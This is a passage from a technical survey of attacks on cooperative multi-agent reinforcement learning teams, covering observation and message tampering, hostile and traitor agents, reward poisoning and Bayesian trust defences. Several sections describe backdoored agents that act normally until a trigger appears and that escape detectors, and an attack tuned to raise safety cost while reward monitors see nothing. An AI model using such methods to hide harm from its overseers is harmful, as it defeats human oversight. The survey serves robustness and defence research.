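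In the replays, the Stalker under the adversarial policy harms its team by leaving at once, hiding until the others are almost defeated, and then approaching the enemy and getting itself killed. Lin and colleagues also saw it sometimes lure teammates away. When it instead takes its own lowest-scored action at each step, it hides and outlives the team. With altered observations, it behaves much as it does under direct control but occasionally takes a less harmful action.

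The average change of 8.33, summed over the 96 inputs, is how much the search needed, not a preset limit. The budget for changes affects which target action is worth choosing. When Lin and colleagues fixed the size of each change at 0.1, targeting the lowest-scored action reduced the win rate to 2%, while targeting the adversarial policy's choices left it at 81%. They attribute failed searches to wide gaps between action scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest-scored action has the widest gap.

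### Planning with a model of the environment

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, object that training an adversarial policy takes many samples and a degree of control over the team that an attacker may not have. Their attack needs no adversarial policy. The attacker records the team's states and actions, trains a network to predict the next state from them, and picks a failure state, such as a robot with no forward speed. At each step, the attacker searches for the small change to an agent's observation that brings the predicted next state closest to that failure state. An attacker that doesn't know which states count as failure can use the state that followed the lowest recorded reward.

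The search still computes gradients through the policies, so the attacker needs their weights. The method also needs recordings of both the trained policy and a policy that acts at random, so someone must have run the robots, or a simulator, with random actions. The prediction network can be crude, however. In one test, an attack using a network trained in a single pass on 200,000 transitions did about as much damage as one using a network trained on a million.

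Pham and colleagues tested the attack on simulated robots in which each limb or joint is a separate agent. On a four-legged robot with one agent per leg, they attacked one agent, changing each input by at most 0.05. On average, their attack reduced the team's reward by 66% more than an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' method did, and several times as much as random noise did.

The 66% compares two reductions in reward, so it doesn't measure how much reward was left. Lin and colleagues designed their method for a short list of discrete actions, so Pham and colleagues had to adapt it to continuous ones. They replaced the paired changes that had worked in StarCraft with an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. The reported margins suggest that the adapted method did less damage than random noise on a six-joint robot when the summed change was limited. A robot's legs also share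 one body, so when one leg fails the whole robot can flip over, as the four-legged one did in an example episode, and the other agents can do little about it.

Pham and colleagues also let the attacker choose which agents to attack at each step. They trained a second network to divide the disturbance among the agents, then attacked the agents given the largest shares. On the six-joint robot, this cut the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed agents and by 80% more than attacking agents at random. In most cases, choosing at random did less damage than always attacking the best fixed agent. Choosing agents this way requires more access, because the attacker must see what every agent sees.

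### More danger at the same reward

More recent work has changed the attacker's aim as well as its method. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent has a safety cost as well as a share in the team's reward, and training maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost below a set limit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Zhu, Jiang and Kong, studies an attacker that tries to raise the cost without lowering the reward, so that anyone monitoring only the reward will not notice the attack.

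The attacker acts after training and has access to the policies, the global state and the critics (the networks that estimated future reward and cost during training). It can alter the observations of $m$ agents, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$. The researchers picked the compromised agents at random so that a lucky choice would not inflate the results. Based on Pham and colleagues' findings, an attacker that could choose which agents to compromise would probably do more damage.

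The method keeps Lin and colleagues' two steps but uses the team's own critic in place of an adversarial policy. The attacker first searches for the combination of actions by the compromised agents that most raises the critic's estimate, assuming that their teammates will make small adjustments to counteract it. It then alters the compromised agents' observations until their policies produce actions close to those. One version, MinMax-C, maximises predicted cost. Another, MinMax-R, maximises predicted reward, which can be dangerous because high-reward actions may lie close to the safety limit.

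In the main test, six agents control parts of two simulated robot hands that turn objects around each other. The safety cost rises by 1 at each step where a particular finger bends too far. The table gives the reward and then the cost for an episode for teams trained with four algorithms, with three of the six agents compromised and $\epsilon = 0.06$.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | MinMax-C |
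|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 / 66.1 | 497.4 / 128.8 | 537.6 / 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 / 0.0 | 597.4 / 0.0 | 626.6 / 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 / 7.2 | 609.7 / 8.1 | 634.9 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 / 26.9 | 501.9 / 46.9 | 552.4 / 46.8 |

As the attacker intended, the cost rose in all four teams while reward stayed at or above its normal level. The MAPPO-Lag and WCMASAC teams stayed safe under random noise of the same size and became unsafe only under the deliberate attack. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, the noise raised the cost about as much as the attack did, so the attack's advantage over noise was in hiding the damage. The standard deviations are large, around 40 for MACPO's cost under both noise and attack.

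The paper also derives an upper limit on the damage from one attacked step:

$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \;\le\; 2m^2 \epsilon L c \left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $V_c$ and $\tilde V_c$ are the expected future costs without and with the attack, $L$ is how sharply a policy's action probabilities can change with its input, $c$ limits how much one agent can influence the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state. The number of compromised agents, $m$, enters twice because attacking $m$ agents shifts the team's policy by up to $mL\epsilon$, and changing the actions of $m$ agents can alter the expected cost by up to $m$ times as much as changing one.

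This suggests that an attacker gains more from compromising additional agents than from making larger changes. In the experiments, cost rose with the number of compromised agents, but more slowly than $m^2$. Going from one compromised agent to three raised the MAPPO-Lag cost from 8.3 to 21.4, whereas growth with $m^2$ would have multiplied it by nine. For MACPO, the increase over the unattacked cost went from 40.4 to 63.7. A larger $\epsilon$ didn't reliably strengthen the attack. On the WCMASAC team, the attack was strongest at an $\epsilon$ of around 0.06 when two or three agents were compromised.

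The attack takes about 0.6 seconds of computing per step. A simulator can be paused for that long, but an attacker targeting a physical robot hand would have to finish before the hand next moved.

### Messages altered on the way

An attacker can corrupt a team's messages by altering them in transit or by having a compromised member send false ones. Altering messages in transit requires breaking into the link between two agents, while a compromised member can use the network access it already has.

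Standen and colleagues note in their survey that messages between learned agents may mean nothing to a human reader. If so, an attacker has less reason to keep its changes small. An interceptor could replace a message completely, and the receiver would still treat it as coming from a trusted source. Published attacks have still mostly made small changes, as observation attacks do.

The same researchers' 2026 paper, *Finding the Weakest Link*, examines which messages an interceptor should alter, for which receiver and when. In earlier work on message attacks, researchers chose the messages arbitrarily or used teams too small to offer a choice. Standen and colleagues give their attacker the receivers' weights and let it alter the messages to one agent per step. The attacker can pick a different agent at each step, so the attack, which the paper calls "single-victim", can mislead several agents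 over an episode.

All three choices rest on one number. The attacker takes a loss $L$ that measures how far the receiver's decision has moved in the desired direction, and computes its gradient with respect to every number $m_{j,k}$ in the message from agent $j$. The score of that message for receiver $i$ is

$$P(o_i, j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L(o_i)}{\partial m_{j,k}} \right|.$$

The attacker selects the highest-scoring messages and targets the receiver whose selected messages have the largest total score, but attacks only if this total exceeds a threshold. It alters the messages by taking 20 small gradient steps, keeping each message within a distance of 1 of the original.

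Of the three losses compared, the usual "untargeted" one only discourages the receiver's preferred action. The "maximum" loss favours the action the receiver scores lowest, and the "weighted" loss favours every action in proportion to how much worse the receiver rates it.

The experiments cover a navigation game, two predator-prey games in which three agents hunt six prey, and two traffic games in which up to five or up to 20 cars cross junctions. Each game is played by one version of the team whose agents send each other everything they observe, and by another that uses RIAL and picks each message from four possibilities. With attacks on roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of steps, this makes 30 scenarios. The table shows the lowest reward that any tested attack produced.

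| Game | Shared observations: no attack | Lowest under attack | RIAL: no attack | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.01 |
| Predator-prey, straight moves | 42.4 | 30.3 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Predator-prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 | 17.1 | 35.5 | 29.7 |
| Traffic, one junction | −1.33 | −18.3 | −1.85 | −2.25 |
| Traffic, four junctions | −28.2 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −32.8 |

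Standen and colleagues report that the new method had the greatest impact in half of the 30 scenarios, where it improved on the older attacks by an average of 42%. The other attacks in the comparison used timing rules from single-agent research, random messages and the untargeted loss. One of the timing rules produced the worst result in the table, 22 collisions per episode at the four junctions, compared with 0.14 for the unattacked team.

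The four-junction game also shows that changing an agent's action can do little harm. One timing rule chose when to attack using the ratio between the receiver's highest and lowest scores. When it attacked half of the steps, it changed the action at every one of those steps, but collisions rose only from 0.14 to 0.16. Another rule, based on the difference between the same two scores, changed the action at 96% of the steps it attacked and caused about 15 collisions.

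The choice of loss made a similar difference. With half the steps attacked, the maximum loss brought the reward down to −218.4 and the untargeted loss only to −31.7. A car can only stop or go, so both losses push it towards the same alternative, but the formulas suggest that the two losses lead to attacks at different moments and on different cars. Other things being equal, the gradient of the maximum loss is largest when the car strongly prefers one action. The untargeted gradient is largest when the car is almost undecided, and a wrong choice then does little harm.

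Choosing the right message mattered less. In the diagonal predator-prey game at the highest attack rate, ranking the messages reduced the reward to 17.1, compared with 20.8 when choosing them at random. At the four junctions with the maximum loss, choosing at random did slightly more damage than ranking at all three attack rates.

Some attacks raised the team's reward. In navigation with shared observations, attacking a quarter of the steps increased it from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. Standen and colleagues explain that the agents had learned mediocre behaviour, which changes intended to harm it sometimes improved. Their method assumes that agents judge their own actions accurately, and they concede that these results contradict the assumption. Attacks guided by an agent's own scores are therefore less reliable the worse the agent is trained.

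### False messages from a trusted member

The RIAL teams look robust in the table partly because of the attack budget. A RIAL message here is a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). These two are a distance of 2 apart, so an attacker limited to a distance of 1 can get at most halfway from one valid message to the next. As a simple defence, Standen and colleagues suggest replacing any invalid message with the nearest valid one. This would undo small alterations, leaving the attacker only the option of replacing the whole message.

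A compromised member doesn't have this difficulty, because it can send the wrong one of the four valid messages. Rounding has no effect on a message that is already valid. A digital signature would expose tampering in transit, but it confirms only that the message came from the member who signed it. The RIAL figures therefore don't measure what a compromised member could do by lying.

When Standen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, they found only two studies in which an attacker composed its own messages. In both, the attacker was trying to maximise its own reward and harmed the team only as a side effect, so neither study measured the most damage that false messages could do. Neither study used broadcast messages, although broadcasting is the most common arrangement and Standen and colleagues expect it to make false messages highly effective.

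Honest teammates may reduce the effect of a false message. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied agents that exchange the internal outputs of their neural networks. One altered message, indistinguishable from a normal one, could severely degrade performance, but its effect weakened as the number of honest agents grew. In some of their experiments, agents combined several views of an object to recognise it, so each extra view added evidence about the same object. A team lacks this protection when only one member has seen what the others need to know, as in the crate game.

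## Control of one agent's actions or policy

An attacker who controls an agent's actions can choose harmful ones directly, without having to manipulate a network trained to help the team. Researchers use "action control" for several different threat models, and a team that withstands one may fail against another.

### Four kinds of action control

The four kinds differ in when the attacker takes over and what it knows at that point.

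- Mixing: at each step, the attacker's action replaces the agent's own with a set probability $q$. This is the mixture that Li, Mao and colleagues used in their 2025 robustness experiments. The attacker's policy may act at random or choose the worst action it can find.
- Overwriting: the team plans an action, and the attacker sees the plan before deciding what to put in its place. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a centrally planned team whose hidden hostile members see the whole joint action and can then change their own parts of it.
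- Replacement: the agent runs the attacker's policy for the whole episode, and its original policy plays no part.
- Backdoor: the attacker retrains the agent's policy so that it behaves normally until a particular event, the trigger, appears in its observations. It then behaves harmfully for a while.

Mixing with a small $q$ is a much weaker attack than replacement, even though it affects nearly every episode. If the attacker acts with probability $q = 0.1$ at each step of a 30-step battle, the chance that it acts at least once is about 96%, but the chance that it acts at ten given steps in a row is one in ten billion. The most harmful behaviour Lin and colleagues saw in StarCraft was leaving the battle and hiding, which takes many consecutive steps. Under mixing, the unit's own policy would keep turning it back. A team's robustness to mixing is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope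 with a member that is hostile throughout.

An attacker who overwrites an agent's actions has more information than one who replaces its policy if overwriting reveals what the teammates are about to do. In the Bayesian game of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the hostile agent acts at the same time as its teammates, so it can only predict their actions.

While a backdoor is active, the agent can do anything a replacement policy could do. At other times it behaves like an ordinary team member, so a test without the trigger won't expose the backdoor. But the attacker must have access to the policy before deployment and be able to produce the trigger afterwards.

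### Lost work and misled teammates

Direct damage is the loss of the agent's own contribution, plus any physical harm it does, such as blocking an aisle. Induced damage is the loss caused when teammates see the agent's behaviour and choose worse actions in response. Spare team members can make up for direct damage, but they don't help with induced damage if they respond to the compromised agent in the same way.

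In the crate game, all the damage from a hostile agent 1 is induced, because the other two agents could carry the crate without it if they didn't follow it to the wrong side. If the crate instead needed three carriers and agent 3 were hostile, all the damage would be direct. The return would be 0 in both cases, so it can't be used alone to distinguish induced damage from direct damage.

A proper measurement therefore needs a baseline in which the agent is merely idle or acts at random. Let $J_0$ be the expected return without an attack, $J_a$ the return under attack and $J_b$ the return with the idle or random agent. Then

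$$J_0 - J_a = (J_0 - J_b) + (J_b - J_a).$$

The first bracketed term is the harm from an ordinary breakdown, and the second is the harm that the attacker's choice of actions adds. Without $J_b$, an attack can look clever even when any malfunctioning agent would have done about as much harm. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft test, random actions alone caused most of the damage.

The two brackets don't correspond exactly to direct and induced damage, because a broken agent can also mislead its teammates. If agent 1 in the crate game picks a side at random, the others follow it and the return is 1/2, even though its strength isn't needed. A unit that stands still may confuse teammates that never saw this in training. Another useful baseline is to remove the agent and retrain the rest, which shows how well a smaller team could do if it were prepared.

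In a simulator, researchers could separate the two kinds of damage more cleanly by letting the agent misbehave while showing its teammates the observations they would have received if it had behaved normally. Any remaining loss would be direct, at least until the true state and the displayed one differed so much that the teammates' actions no longer made sense. Some of the backdoor attacks described below already make a one-step comparison of this kind, but they use it to train the attacker.

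### Adversarial Minority Influence

Adversarial Minority Influence is the best-known attack aimed at induced damage. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) named it in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* after the way a small group can sway a majority. It is a replacement attack in which the compromised agent learns a hostile policy by trial and error while its teammates' policies stay frozen. The agent earns extra reward for steering its teammates.

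To know whether it is steering them, the attacker trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", chooses a target action for each teammate, and learns by trial and error which targets lead to the worst long-run result. In outline, the compromised agent's reward at each step is

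$$r_t = r^{\text{adv}}_t + \lambda \sum_i d\big(\bar p_{i,t+1},\, a^{\text{target}}_{i,t+1}\big).$$

$r^{\text{adv}}$ is the reward for harming the task, and $\bar p_{i,t+1}$ is the predicted distribution of teammate $i$'s next action, averaged over the actions the attacker might have taken. The score $d$ rises as the prediction gets closer to the target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this score. The attacker needs the oracle only during training.

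The averaging is there to close a loophole. A common measure of influence between agents is mutual information, which for this purpose is

$$H(a_{i,t+1}) - H(a_{i,t+1} \mid a^{\text{adv}}_t),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty, given the state and the teammates' current actions. An attacker can raise this number by making the second term small, that is, by choosing actions that go along with what its teammates were about to do anyway. Its action then predicts theirs without changing them. Since the teammates are frozen and only the attacker is learning, this is the easy way to score well. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term. When they rewarded ordinary mutual information instead, the attack often did worse than one with no influence reward at all, and the result deteriorated as they increased its weight.

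In this threat model, the attacker cannot manipulate its teammates' observations or choose which agent to control. It does not have the teammates' architectures, weights, gradients or rewards. It can access the state and reward only during training, and once deployed it must rely only on its local observation history.

Even under these restrictions, the attacker needs a simulator in which the real frozen teammates play, and must be able to record their actions there. The paper calls this black-box access. The attacker also cannot choose which agent to control. In the experiments it always controls the first agent, so the results don't show how much harm it could do by controlling a more important one.

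#### Results in simulation

Adversarial Minority Influence was tested against teams trained with MAPPO on six StarCraft maps and on six tasks in which separate agents control the joints of a simulated robot. It was compared with three attacks from two-player games and with a multi-agent observation attack, which was altered for the comparison so that it could control actions freely. Adversarial Minority Influence did best in 10 of the 12 tasks.

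One of the compared attacks, by Gleave and colleagues, is the same as the new method with $\lambda = 0$. The difference between their results shows what the influence reward adds when both attackers have the same control over the same agent. It doesn't show how much of the total damage comes from misleading teammates, since the $\lambda = 0$ attacker can also mislead them if that increases its reward. The comparison includes no idle or random agent, so the damage from simply losing a team member remains unknown.

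Against frozen teammates, a perfectly trained attacker would do the most harm possible, as measured by $r^{\text{adv}}$, even without the influence reward ($\lambda = 0$). The influence reward helps the attacker find good strategies when training is limited, but too large a $\lambda$ makes them harder to find. The best tested $\lambda$ was 0.1 on one StarCraft map and 1 on one robot task, with worse results at 10.

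Replays from a battle of ten soldiers against eleven show signs of induced damage. Some teammates moved north while others went straight east, so they met the enemy in two groups. Soldiers also spread their fire over several enemies instead of killing one at a time, as they normally would. Both changes matched the oracle's targets. However, the team was already outnumbered, and one idle soldier would have left it fighting nine against eleven.

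#### Ten robots in a room

The clearest evidence for Adversarial Minority Influence comes from a physical test with ten e-puck2 robots, which start scattered around an arena and must gather. The researchers trained the team and the attacker in simulation, froze their policies, and ran each attack ten times on the real robots. The attacker's reward was the distance between the robots. Adversarial Minority Influence earned an average reward 5.43 higher than the best competing attack, a statistically significant difference.

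Under the competing attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under Adversarial Minority Influence, one teammate left the majority and gathered with the hostile robot. The damage from the competing attacks thus appears to be direct, while the loss of the teammate is visible induced damage.

Ten robots form 45 pairs. If only the hostile robot stays away, 9 of those pairs are far apart. If it takes one teammate along, the two are far from the other eight, and the number rises to 16. So even in a successful attack, more than half of the separated pairs would result from the hostile robot's own absence, without any deception. The other eight robots still completed their task.

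### Backdoors in a single agent

In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) retrain one member of a fully trained team while freezing the others. In their threat model, the attacker could be a user who contributes an agent to the system or a contractor to whom the training has been outsourced. Either attacker can modify observations and rewards in the training data but not the structure of the network.

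The trigger is an enemy unit moving west, east, west and east again over five steps, at set distances from the backdoored agent. At deployment, the attacker must therefore control something that moves within the agent's view. The agent's network has a memory, so it can recognise the whole sequence even though no single observation looks unusual. The attack lasts 20 steps after the trigger is complete.

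During those 20 steps of training, the agent receives a mixture of two rewards. One is the team's reward inverted, $R_{\max} + R_{\min} - R_t$. The other is the number of teammates whose next action differs from what it would have been if the agent had behaved normally. To compare the two cases, the attacker runs one step with the normal action, rewinds the simulator and the networks' memories, and runs the step again with the harmful action. The attacker therefore needs a simulator that can be rewound and working copies of every teammate's policy. An outside contractor might well have both, but a user who contributes only one agent might not.

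The attack was tested on the StarCraft map 8m, where eight soldiers fight eight, against QMIX and VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' scores. The reported attack success rates were 91.6% for VDN and 90.7% for QMIX, and clean performance changed by 3.7% and 3.9%, respectively.

"Success rate" here means the relative fall in the team's win rate, $|w_{\text{trigger}} - w_{\text{clean}}| / w_{\text{clean}}$. VDN's clean win rate was 95.6%, so the published figures imply that the backdoored team won about 92% of its battles without the trigger and 8% with it.

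The same study tested each reward on its own. The reversed team reward gave attack success rates of 79.1% on VDN and 69.0% on QMIX, while the reward for changing teammates' actions gave 13.2% and 11.2%. Agents trained on the second reward did little harm even though the attacker had full control for 20 steps, because a different action isn't necessarily a worse one. Combining the two rewards worked best, which suggests that changing teammates' actions is useful mainly when something else directs the changes towards failure.

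*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends this work and provides that direction differently. It replaces the reversed reward with one for bringing the teammates' observations closer to a recorded failure, much as Pham and colleagues did when attacking observations. The attacker's access is otherwise the same, including the rewinding. The table gives win rates for three StarCraft maps.

| Map | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
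|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

By the paper's measure, these are success rates of 81.1% to 100%. Without the trigger, the win rate drops by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points. The drops are largest in the MAPPO teams, where the attack is also least effective. The two papers' clean-performance figures are not directly comparable, because the 2024 study measured the change in win rate and Fang and colleagues use the same name for the change in reward. For VDN on 8m, the 2024 study's figure is 3.7%, while Fang and colleagues' is 1.6% by reward and 2.0% by win rate.

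Neither study reports what happens if the trigger makes the agent stand still, but the effect could be large. On 3m, where the success rate is highest for QMIX and VDN, an idle agent would leave two soldiers fighting three. A 20-step attack can also be long relative to a battle. In the 2024 paper's example, the attack ran from step 11 to step 30, while the comparable clean battle was over by step 31.

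In replays, the backdoored soldier walks away from the fighting but stays in view. Some teammates react by moving out of position or no longer shooting, and the rest face the enemy alone. The backdoored soldier dies last. This is consistent with the soldier inducing damage through its teammates' reactions as well as withholding its own firepower, although we can't tell from a replay how much each contributed.

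The delay between trigger and harm also makes the backdoor harder to find. Fang and colleagues tried two detection methods from image recognition on a VDN team, and neither distinguished triggered samples from clean ones. BIRD, designed for reinforcement learning, looks for a sudden fall in reward while a suspected trigger is present. It detected the backdoor in only two of the nine combinations of map and algorithm, because the reward hadn't yet fallen while the trigger was visible.

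*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) splits a backdoor among several malicious agents, instead of relying on one, and these agents share their policies with honest ones. Each shared policy contains only a fragment of the backdoor, but an honest agent that averages them assembles the whole backdoor in its own policy. The attack exploits the sharing of policies during training, and inspecting one suspicious agent wouldn't solve the problem.

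### Traitors added to a full team

Keeping the original team complete is another way to avoid confusing the effect of an attack with the effect of losing a member. *CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained teams of six or eight StarCraft soldiers to beat an equal number of enemies, froze their policies, and then added one, two or three "traitors" to their side. The traitors can't shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them and appear in their view.

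The traitors learn from the negative of the team's reward, plus a bonus for moving the team into unfamiliar positions. Unfamiliarity is the error of a prediction network, which is larger for positions the network has rarely seen. The bonus at each step is the discounted unfamiliarity of the new position minus the unfamiliarity of the old one. These terms cancel over an episode, except for a starting value the traitors can't affect, so the bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best for them.

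Chen and colleagues compared this attack with traitors that stand still, traitors that act at random, and traitors trained without the bonus. Without a traitor, the six-soldier team won nearly 100% of its battles. Under all three learning algorithms, the full attack reduced the team's win rate more than any baseline did. Adding more traitors did more damage, and the full attack's advantage over training without the bonus was clearer with two or more traitors. The results appear mostly as curves, so precise figures are hard to give.

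Because all the original soldiers remain, none of this damage comes from losing a soldier's contribution. Some of it is physical, from collisions that break up the formation. After colliding with their teammates early on, the traitors move back and forth at the edge of the teammates' view, which Chen and colleagues believe influences the teammates' decisions. The idle baseline also controls for the effect of an extra unit on the field. This design is cleaner, but it assumes a different threat model, in which the attacker must get an additional agent accepted into the team and the teammates have never trained with a unit in that place.

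### A defence that learns whom to trust

If a team knew which member was hostile, it could ignore that member, and induced damage would largely disappear. Li and colleagues, some of whom also developed Adversarial Minority Influence, build their defence on this idea. They treat the hidden switch $\theta^i$ as agent $i$'s "type", either cooperative or hostile. This makes the situation a Bayesian game, in which players don't know each other's types and must act on their beliefs about them.

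Each agent starts with a prior probability for each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent gives a teammate a 10% chance of being hostile, then sees the teammate make a move that a hostile agent would make 50% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. The probability rises to about 53%, and a second such move raises it to about 92%. The policies are still frozen, but they take the belief as an input, so behaviour can change during an episode.

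Many earlier defences prepare for an average over all types. In the notation of the paper, they look for a policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected future return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. This is the *ex ante* solution, and it tends to be too suspicious of honest teammates and too trusting of a hostile one. The *ex interim* solution replaces the prior $p(\theta)$ with the belief $p(\theta \mid H)$, based on what the agent has observed so far. The agent can then cooperate closely with those it has come to trust.

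#### What the theory guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that both kinds of solution exist if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, the policies are stationary, and the set of types is compact. The best policies may have to be random, because an attacker could exploit a predictable one. The main guarantee is that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst-case attacker. This requires a finite number of types, each with a non-zero prior probability.

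The guarantee compares two defences and does not limit how much the team may lose. It also does not cover the early part of an episode, when beliefs about teammates' types are still poor. This matters in short episodes, and a StarCraft battle may be over in 30 steps. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the true types, which can only happen if honest and hostile members eventually behave differently. If a hostile member cooperates until a decisive moment, its teammates have little evidence of its type before then.

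The working algorithm departs from the theory because applying Bayes' rule exactly would require knowing the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent doesn't know. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate which agents are hostile from each agent's own history, with the true types from the simulator as training labels. The attacker and the team learn together, but the attacker learns faster so that the team always faces a nearly optimal opponent. Li and colleagues prove convergence under certain assumptions, but guaranteeing global convergence from a finite amount of data remains an open problem.

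#### How well it works

The researchers tested the defence on a small matrix game, Level-Based Foraging and a StarCraft map where four soldiers fight three. After training each team, they trained a new attacker against each member in turn. In all three settings, the defended teams came close to the highest reward achievable under attack and did about as well as an idealised version that was told which agent was hostile. Without an attack, they did about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

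On the StarCraft map, when one of the four soldiers turns hostile, the other three are left to fight three opponents. The defended team still earned nearly the full reward, so losing one soldier did little harm to a prepared team on this map. The undefended teams' losses were mostly avoidable, and happened either because the attacker misled them or because they had never learned to win an even fight.

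Both causes appear in the replays. In one battle, a hostile soldier moved down the map and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last teammate alone against three enemies. In another, a team trained with the *ex ante* method saw the hostile soldier advance, and two injured members retreated as if help were coming, exposing a third, which the enemy killed at once. The ordinary MAPPO team had not mastered basic tactics such as concentrating its fire.

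The defence also helped against threats it had not been trained on, including random teammates, altered observations and attackers trained against a different team. Its average reward across these threats was 25.45% higher than the baselines' in StarCraft and just under 6% higher in each of the other two settings. A competing method designed for false observations withstood them but failed against hostile actions, which is consistent with the ordering argument for the two channels.

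All of these tests assume one hostile agent whose type doesn't change during the episode. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) identifies fixed types as a general assumption of such defences. A backdoored teammate would be a hard test of this assumption, because every normal step before the trigger gives the other agents more reason to trust it. The published evaluation doesn't include backdoors.

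More recent work relaxes other parts of the model. Sun and Wang describe an extension of the Bayesian approach to games in which agents have different rewards and an attacker may corrupt up to a set number of them. Their own method needs no prior over who is hostile and doesn't try to identify the hostile agents. The team learns over many episodes from its planned actions and their visible results, without seeing which actions took effect. However, the method needs a central planner, and the same members must stay compromised throughout. Sun and Wang also use a pair of situations that look identical to the team to prove that, if the hostile members hold back while the team is learning, no learning method can assure the team that its policy will withstand them later.

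## Altered rewards and altered environments

Agents learn from rewards but act only on their observations and past actions, so altering a frozen team's rewards does no harm, as in the crate game. Reward attacks matter only during training, or in a team that keeps learning after deployment.

### One agent's reward or the team's

Centralised training usually feeds the team's single reward to one learning algorithm, so an attacker who alters that reward mistrains every agent. If the agents learn separately and each receives its own copy of the reward, the attacker can alter one copy without changing the others.

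Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked the team's shared reward in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. While training StarCraft teams, they flipped the sign of the largest 10% of the rewards in each episode. The attacker needs no access to the policies, but has to intercept each whole episode before the algorithm learns from it in order to know which rewards were the largest.

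Flipping the sign of just a few rewards can reverse what the team is trying to do. For example, a ten-step battle might give a reward of 1 at four steps and 16 at the last, when the team wins. Flipping the 16 changes the return for winning from 20 to −12, so running away, which returns 0, becomes the better choice.

The table gives the average team reward, with the win rate in brackets. For comparison, the last column shows a separate test in which the team trained normally and one unit turned hostile afterwards. On the map 11m, each side has eleven soldiers.

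| Map | Algorithm | No attack | Rewards flipped in training | One hostile unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 19.74 (96.9%) | 5.32 (0%) | 10.07 (0%) |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 20.00 (100%) | 0.00 (0%) | 11.59 (0%) |
| 11m | QMIX | 20.00 (100%) | 0.00 (0%) | 9.88 (6.3%) |
| 11m | MAPPO | 20.00 (100%) | 5.89 (0%) | 10.53 (0%) |

The mistrained teams killed fewer than 0.2 enemies per battle on average, while the teams with a hostile unit still killed between 1.3 and 6.3. In replays, Guo and colleagues saw the mistrained agents flee, which makes sense if training punished them for hurting the enemy. The QMIX team on 11m fits this account, since it lost only about two of its eleven soldiers per battle. The MAPPO team on the same map lost all eleven, so it had learned to avoid fighting but not how to escape. Each figure comes from 32 battles. Guo and colleagues didn't test altering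 a randomly chosen 10% of rewards, so we don't know how much choosing the largest ones mattered.

Yao and colleagues studied the other case, in which the attacker alters a single learner's reward. Their agents repeatedly choose quantities, such as how much of a product to make, and each sees only its own payoff. The attacker picks an agent $k$ and, when it takes action $x_k$, gives it the payoff for $x_k + \delta$ plus a correction. Agent $k$ then settles at a distance $\delta$ from its best action, the others adjust to it, and the group ends up with a different set of actions.

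The correction makes the false payoff equal the true one at the action where agent $k$ will settle, so the attacker has less and less to alter as learning converges. Over $T$ rounds, the total alteration grows no faster than $T^{5/6}$ against the fastest-converging algorithm considered, and no faster than $T^{8/9}$ against a slower one. The theory is about self-interested agents, but it also covers a team if the shared reward, as a function of everyone's actions, has a single peak and curves downward strongly enough in every direction. The reward in a StarCraft battle is far from meeting these conditions.

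### An attacker between the learners and the environment

The most complete theory of reward poisoning with several learners assumes an attacker with far more access than one compromised agent would have. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) place the attacker between all the agents and the environment, where it sees every state, action and reward. The attacker can replace any action before it takes effect and any reward before an agent receives it, and the agents don't know the attacker is there. The setting is a general Markov game, in which every agent may have its own reward, so cooperative teams are only a special case.

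There are $m$ agents, $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and $T = KH$ steps in total. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the agents to learn a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, and its performance has two measures:

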